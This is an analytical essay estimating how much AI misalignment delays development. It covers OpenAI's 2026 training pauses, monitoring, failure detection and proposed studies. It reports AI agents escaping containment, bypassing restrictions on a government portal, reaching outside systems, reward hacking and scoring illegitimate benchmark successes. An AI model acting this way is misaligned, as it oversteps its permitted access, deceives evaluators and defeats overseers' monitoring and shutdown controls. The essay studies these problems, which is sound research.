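The delay depends on how useful the work on other models was. As a toy calculation, suppose progress is proportional to useful computing. Each week under the restrictions then delayed overall progress by about a day if the work on other models was useless, and by about 15 hours if it was half as useful as the Astra work. Astra itself was delayed more, because at 41% of its previous allocation, a week of Astra work takes nearly two and a half weeks. A restriction on one model can therefore delay that model by weeks but the company's research by only days.

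The August restrictions were a response to Astra's capabilities, not to misalignment. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its voluntary policy on dangerous capabilities, commits the company to "halt further development" of a model at the critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached that level. Even a perfectly aligned Astra would have faced restrictions, because people could misuse it. TechSpot attributes Astra's slower release to its cyber capabilities, so that delay doesn't count as time lost to misalignment.

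The pauses for misalignment may have been harder to work around, because the September pause covered all of OpenAI's most capable models at once and the July shutdown disabled a service that many projects shared. OpenAI reported that the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply after 20 July, while teams adapted to the new environment. Most of the Astra-class computing from then until 6 August went to runs meant to test the security changes. OpenAI wrote in August that the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

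### Alignment or containment?

Both pauses began when agents did things nobody had asked them to do. The July break-out was reward hacking on a large scale. But the agents also relied on gaps in the barriers around them, and OpenAI spent much of the downtime repairing those barriers and expanding its monitoring. Either better-behaved agents or better barriers would have avoided the pauses, so crediting alignment with 25 days and security with another 25 would count the same days twice.

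It is also unclear how much alignment progress it would have taken to avoid the pauses. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 (Beijing Business Today), in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), reports that OpenAI's training already penalised escapes like the one in September. A slightly better version of the same training might have made no difference. The length of a pause is the time a complete fix would have saved, but one research project might only have made the escape a little less likely. If a project had cut the chance of the September escape by a tenth, its expected saving would have been about one day of an 11-day pause.

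OpenAI put the largest run on hold because it wanted more evidence of aligned behaviour before going ahead. This is the clearest case of a delay due to alignment, though its length is less certain than that of the other delays.

### When better detection causes delay

Misbehaviour leads to a pause only if someone notices it. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government statistics portal in June, and that the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI's first publicly known halt of the year came in July, after the Hugging Face attack, so the June incident seems to have delayed nothing at the time. After an escape in September, OpenAI's monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

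Research that makes misbehaviour easier to detect can therefore lead to more pauses. Suppose a company's agents have four serious failures a year, its monitors catch half of them, and each caught failure leads to a two-week pause. The company loses four weeks a year. With monitors that catch every failure, it loses eight. If alignment training also halves the number of failures, it loses four again. Someone who looked only at the pauses would conclude that alignment research had changed nothing, although the agents now fail half as often.

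Failures that nobody catches can still cause delays later. If an uncaught failure has a one in four chance of becoming a public incident that stops work for eight weeks, it delays work by two weeks on average, as much as catching it would have. If a public incident is more likely or takes longer to recover from, better detection saves time overall. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report on the July attack that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. An earlier response might have shortened the pause.

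The September pause was shorter than the July one, which fits the idea that early detection saves time. But OpenAI considered the September incident less serious, and two pauses are too few to separate the effect of early detection from the effect of severity.

Monitors also raise false alarms. If OpenAI's teams can't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is a false positive, they are supposed to pause the activity, so false alarms will probably cause some future pauses. A more accurate monitor would prevent those pauses without any change in the agents.

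### Delays that companies didn't announce

The public record is incomplete because companies can stop work without telling anyone. On 20 July OpenAI disclosed that it had paused staff access to an internal model designed to work autonomously for very long periods. During limited, monitored use, the model had shown unwanted behaviour that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. OpenAI wrote new tests, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access. Misalignment directly delayed the deployment of an autonomous agent, and the public learned of the delay only after it was over. According to IT Brief New Zealand, limited internal use had resumed several weeks before the disclosure.

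News of OpenAI's July pause also came out gradually. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported on 30 July that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the attack forced the company to pause training. OpenAI formally announced the pause and its length almost three weeks later. A smaller pause that didn't follow a public attack might never have become public.

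Public reports show that Anthropic has moved staff and restricted training, but they don't give dates for either. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company argued in August that its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. But Beijing Business Today reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which its models had reached outside systems. In response, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze the settings of some reinforcement learning environments, and paused non-essential training. The training pause probably caused little delay, since the work was non-essential. Moving the engineers may have delayed products more, but that delay would not show up in any announced pause.

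The longest known delay, Anthropic's six-month hold on its first Claude model, came before all of these. It lasted about seven times as long as OpenAI's two pauses combined, though doubts about the model's safety were only part of the reason.

### Does alignment now set the pace?

In September, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Pachocki, 2026, *An Alien Mind*). If alignment already determined the pace of AI progress, each month saved on alignment would make more capable agents arrive a month sooner.

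Pachocki's statement is about how fast a lab could responsibly go, and a lab could go faster than that. The words "for much longer" also imply that the limit was still ahead. He expected general AI progress to be increasingly "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring", which is a somewhat different limit from alignment itself. A lab that made its models better behaved but couldn't verify it would still have to wait if it required that confidence before proceeding. Pachocki considers the ability to check alignment techniques arguably even more important than the techniques themselves.

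OpenAI's record gives the claim some support. Its two pauses covered 25 of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October, about a third, and on those days alignment failures limited its most advanced training. The second pause began only two weeks after Pachocki's essay, and *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to pause again as AI develops.

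But OpenAI resumed after strengthening its containment, without having solved alignment, and it began rolling out Astra a few days before the essay appeared. The share of tasks that its agents finish for researchers without help also kept rising between March and October, though the agents in use by October may have depended little on the stopped runs. METR's trend can't show whether the pause slowed progress. At a 3.6-month doubling time, 25 lost days would make horizons about 15% shorter, and each model's horizon is far too uncertain for a difference that small to be detected.

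In his essay, Pachocki says the strongest argument he sees for training much smarter models quickly is that defenders will need them against other dangerous AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. A company that accepts the argument may keep training smarter models even when its confidence in alignment is low. The Rundown AI points out that the essay doesn't specify conditions for stopping or restarting, so it can't be used to estimate how long a lack of alignment would delay a company.

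Competition limits how much one company's pause delays agents overall. Suppose OpenAI is 10 days ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for 25 days. The rival reaches the same level 10 days after OpenAI would have, so if customers can easily switch, the world waits only 10 days. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company proposal, OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. The company wants all frontier developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before they pass agreed capability thresholds, starting with a check on how well people can monitor a model.

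Under a rule like that, alignment work would have more effect on when the next level of capability arrives. If every company had to wait at the same threshold, no rival could go ahead, and a method that let them all pass the check a month sooner would bring that level forward by up to a month. For now, each company decides when to stop, and OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify the exact threshold or what a company would have to do to pass.

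## What evidence could settle the size of the effect?

OpenAI's pauses give a rough estimate of how much time one company lost because its agents misbehaved. Most estimates for the other routes from alignment progress to earlier deployment are toy calculations. Six kinds of study could replace some of them with measurements. AI companies hold most of the data, so better estimates depend on what they are willing to study and publish, as well as on how the studies are designed.

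### Two versions of one model

A company could train two versions of an agent from the same base model, leaving some of the alignment training out of one, and assign users to the versions at random. It would then compare how much autonomy the two groups grant, for example how often they let the agent act without approval. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike.

To turn the difference into time, the company also needs to know how fast autonomy is growing anyway. Suppose users of the less aligned version let the agent run without approval in 20% of sessions, and this share rises by 2 percentage points a month. If the share is 26% with the better-aligned version, the extra training brings autonomy forward by three months. If it is 20.5%, the gain is about a week.

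Small effects take many users to detect. Telling 20% from 21%, a difference of half a month in this example, takes about 26,000 users per version if each user counts once. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, so a large company has enough users.

The versions would probably also differ in skill, because training on human preferences tends to raise capability. Researchers could check this by giving both versions tasks that offer no way to cheat. Users also learn slowly, so an experiment lasting a few weeks might miss a difference that would appear after six months.

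Approval is also a weak measure of trust. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A user who approves everything without reading it has already given the agent nearly full autonomy, whatever the settings are. Better measures would be how long users look at a request, or how often they catch a harmless mistake that experimenters planted.

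An agent could also win trust by writing convincing reports of bad work. That would bring deployment forward, but not because of progress in alignment, so the company running the experiment should track how often accepted work later turns out to be wrong. An experiment inside one product also can't measure the investment that a more trustworthy agent might attract.

### Staged releases

A company could measure the effect by giving an alignment improvement to some customers before others and comparing how much autonomy changes in each group. Suppose that over two months the share of unapproved sessions rises from 30% to 38% among customers with the improvement, and from 28% to 33% among those still waiting. The improvement added 3 points. Autonomy was growing by 2.5 points a month without it, so the improvement brought the increase forward by about 1.2 months.

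Comparing customers who get a new model early with those who get it later is cheaper than training a second version of the model, but the results are harder to interpret. Companies usually release improvements in behaviour and skill together, in the same new model. They may release it first to their most eager customers, whose use was already growing faster, and customers who know an improvement is coming may put off difficult jobs until it arrives. Choosing the order of release at random would deal with the differences between customers, but it wouldn't separate the effect of alignment from that of skill.

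A close real-world case is Claude Code's auto mode, which lets the agent skip permission requests and which Anthropic made the default on four kinds of subscription. Anthropic reports that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested, and that adopters on its Teams and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). But those adopters chose auto mode, and were probably heavier users to begin with. Comparing customers whose default changed with customers whose default didn't, before and after the change, would give much better evidence. It would still measure the effect of a setting and its safeguards, which is not quite the effect of a better-behaved model.

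### Sorting real failures by cause

A third kind of study would take failed runs from real use and record whether the agent lacked the skill, misbehaved or both. This would estimate the share of the hazard that comes from alignment failures, which the two-part hazard model depends on. If horizons double every 3.6 months, halving alignment failures saves about a week when they make up 10% of the hazard, a month and a half when they make up 50%, and almost two and a half months when they make up 75%.

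Classifying 400 failures by cause would be enough to estimate alignment's share to within about 5 percentage points. Disagreement about causes matters more than sample size. In the earlier toy example, alignment's share ranged from 29% to 57% depending on how the analyst treated runs with both problems, so halving the alignment failures would save between 0.8 and 1.7 months.

Researchers could help settle this by restarting failed runs from just before the agent cheated, blocking the shortcut and seeing whether the agent finishes the job honestly. If it does, the failure was one of alignment, and if it gets stuck, it lacked the skill as well. Doing this for METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol could narrow the estimated effect of stopping the cheating, which now ranges from zero to nine and a half months.

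Reviewers need to look at successes too. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that on METR tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate. If 16% of an agent's apparent successes are false, they make up about 10% of all its failures when it appears to succeed 40% of the time, and 39% when it appears to succeed 80% of the time. Leaving them out would therefore understate alignment's share of failures most for the best agents.

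Those agents may also be the hardest to check, because companies often use AI to classify customers' sessions. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model monitored agents for signs that they were secretly pursuing a second task. The monitor's accuracy depended on how capable it was relative to the agent.

Logs also leave out the jobs that people never hand over. If distrust keeps agents away from payments, the logs will contain few failures involving payments. Surveys can reach the people who withhold these jobs, but they rarely separate the causes of distrust. In a study of over 80,000 people that Rabanser and colleagues cite, unreliability was the most common concern about AI, a category that included invented facts, ordinary mistakes and the burden of checking.

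### Testing for rare failures

Some jobs need agents that almost never fail. If an agent has the same chance p of failing each of n separate tasks, its chance of completing them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence, that chance has to be 5% or less, which takes about 3 ÷ p tasks without a failure.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tasks needed if none fails | Tasks needed if one fails |
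|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | About 474,000 |

An agent has to be far better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. One that fails once in 2,000 tasks has a 22% chance of completing 2,995 without a failure, and one that fails once in 10,000 has a 74% chance. Some industries set targets too strict to verify directly by testing. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate would take three billion flight hours without such an error.

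The tasks have to be different. Because agents mostly solve a given task every time or never, running 500 tasks six times each gives little more information than running them once. Even if the agent never failed, those runs would rule out only failure rates above about 0.6%. The answer keys also have to be almost perfect. If 1% of 3,000 tasks had faulty keys, a flawless agent would appear to fail about 30 of them, and the airline tasks in τ-bench had a much higher error rate.

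Finding out which curve describes agents' failures would take less work, and it matters because the candidate curves give different estimates of how far away highly reliable agents are. Hamilton, who refitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, estimated that telling it apart from METR's own curve would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, but this was for failure rates of around 1 in 10,000. Slightly longer tasks would produce more failures, so fewer would be needed. Suppose an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours attempts 1,000 different tasks that each take a person 12 minutes. A constant hazard rate implies 3 or 4 failures, METR's curve implies about 10, and a Weibull curve with k at 0.6 implies about 28. People could do all of these tasks in about 200 hours, so the human times would be cheap to measure.

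That test would show how long the wait for reliable agents is likely to be. To find out how much alignment shortens it, researchers would have to test versions of a model with and without alignment training. If the better-aligned version failed half as often, the effect on the most demanding jobs would be large. Equal failure rates would mean that the agents were limited by skill instead. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,700 tasks per version, and a fall from 0.1% to 0.05% takes about 47,000. Outside researchers can test a public model themselves, but only the developer can supply the version without alignment training.

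### A public record of pauses

Companies know when and why they pause work, and they could publish when each pause started and ended, what stopped, where the computing power went, and whether the work resumed or started over. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety, but only OpenAI has given the dates needed to calculate the total time.

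One company's record for one year is weak evidence of how often it will pause in future. If pauses come at random, two in a year are consistent with a long-run average of between one every four years and seven a year. At OpenAI's average length of 12.5 days, that is 3 to 90 lost days a year. If ten years of records, such as two years from each of five companies, contained 20 pauses of the same average length, the range would narrow to 15 to 39 days a year for each company.

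If alignment has a large effect on the pace of development, pauses for misbehaviour should take up a substantial part of the year and stop the most advanced work. If the effect is small, pauses should be rare, or companies should be able to move their chips to other work that is nearly as useful. Better monitoring can add pauses even if agents behave no worse, so a record of pauses should also list serious incidents that didn't lead to one, including those that outsiders found. Companies might also describe the same event as a security problem or an alignment problem, depending on which sounds better, so the record needs to describe what the agent did.

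### Conditional forecasts

None of these studies covers the whole field of alignment research or its effect on the whole economy, but we can ask forecasters about both. They could estimate when half of large software firms will let agents release code that no person has read, first assuming that METR finds cheating in fewer than 1% of runs by the end of 2027, and then assuming that it doesn't. A gap of a year between the two dates would suggest a large effect, and a gap of a week or two a small one.

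Some of the gap may come from faster AI research in general rather than from the milestone. Suppose the median dates are March and June 2028, but forecasters also expect AI research to be about two months ahead in a world with less cheating. Alignment then accounts for only one of the three months. Asking forecasters to predict capability under each assumption would help to separate the effect of alignment from that of general progress. The milestone may also be unreliable because, as Cotra points out, it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks.

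Forecasters have a mixed record on this kind of question. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, well below METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration. In January, Cotra forecast that the best time horizon at the end of 2026 would be around 15 hours at the 20th percentile and 40 hours at the 80th. Seven weeks later, Cotra already thought this was much too conservative.

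Surveying company staff may not be better. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in a risk report, citing the sample size, the framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. Until better data exist, forecasters would also be relying on guesses much like those Christiano and Habryka made for ChatGPT.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

An outside evaluator with access to a company's data could run some of these studies without the company having to publish everything. The best example so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It assessed how much AI, rather than alignment, is speeding up research at Anthropic, but it ran into problems that any study of alignment's effect would probably face.

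Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says METR's work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October and included about fifteen staff interviews. METR's description, which Mowshowitz quotes, says the data included training metrics, computing power, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for such work.

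Access let METR check Anthropic's public claims. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report was less certain, and that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

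Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from what METR published. METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. METR could still disclose that the redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the missing items. Even Cotra, who works at METR, had to rely on the public version when analysing the result.

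The published evidence leaves a lot of room for disagreement. Anthropic's benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, but Bot Mutiny reports that this figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The redacted evidence might not have settled the matter either, since METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

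Anthropic also influenced what METR looked at. Partway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. That check was probably the most useful part for estimating alignment's effect, because it would have shown how much of the research would not happen without alignment work. Bot Mutiny adds that METR had not reached any conclusion on the split, and that METR acknowledges its criticism of redactions could affect its future access.

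That access is voluntary. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would get access similar to employees' access. A month earlier, the company had declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

Parliament has not got any further so far. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked for the full report in November. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

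Results on alignment's effect might need less redaction than METR's evidence did. A rival would learn very little about how to train a model from the percentage of failures that come from misbehaviour, or from the extra autonomy users give to a better-behaved version. Companies might still want to hide these results, because few would like to tell customers how often their agents cheat.

### Which studies to run first

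The table ranks the six designs by how much uncertainty each would probably remove relative to its cost. The ranking is a judgment, since nobody has estimated what these studies would cost.

| Rank | Study | Who holds the data | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sorting failures by cause | AI companies, and customers who see what happened later | A few months of skilled reviewers' time |
| 2 | Two versions of one model | AI companies | Giving some users a worse-behaved agent |
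| 3 | Public record of pauses | AI companies | Very little, apart from embarrassment |
| 4 | Staged releases | AI companies | Delaying an improvement for some customers |
| 5 | Tests for rare failures | Anyone, for public models | Thousands of tasks with reliable answers |
| 6 | Conditional forecasts | Anyone | Very little |

Sorting failures comes first because the runs already exist and the estimate depends heavily on alignment's share of the hazard. If two reviewers each spent half an hour on each of 400 failures, the sorting would take 400 hours, or about ten weeks of one person's work. METR's assessment of Anthropic took more than twice as much work. Rerunning the failures and reviewing apparent successes would add more, but probably not enough to change the ranking.

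The experiment with two versions would cost more, and a company might reasonably hesitate to give customers an agent it knows to be less honest. Limiting the experiment to the company's own staff or to low-stakes work would avoid some of the harm, but the results would then apply to fewer users. The experiment ranks second because it is the only design here that directly measures how much more autonomy people grant to a better-behaved agent, and the existing evidence can't separate distrust from unfamiliarity. A staged release in random order would be nearly as good if it improved only alignment, but that seems rare, so staged releases rank lower.

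Companies could start keeping the record of pauses now because it takes few resources, but it covers only one route and would take a couple of years to become informative. Tests for rare failures take a lot of resources at the strictest standards, and they are better evidence of when reliable agents will arrive than of how much alignment work has to do with it. The smaller version with 1,000 short tasks is worth running sooner, because it could show whether a highly reliable agent is months or years away.

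Forecasts are easy to collect but rank last as evidence because they would mostly repeat the existing disagreement. They would become more useful once forecasters could start from an estimate of the share of real agent failures caused by misalignment.
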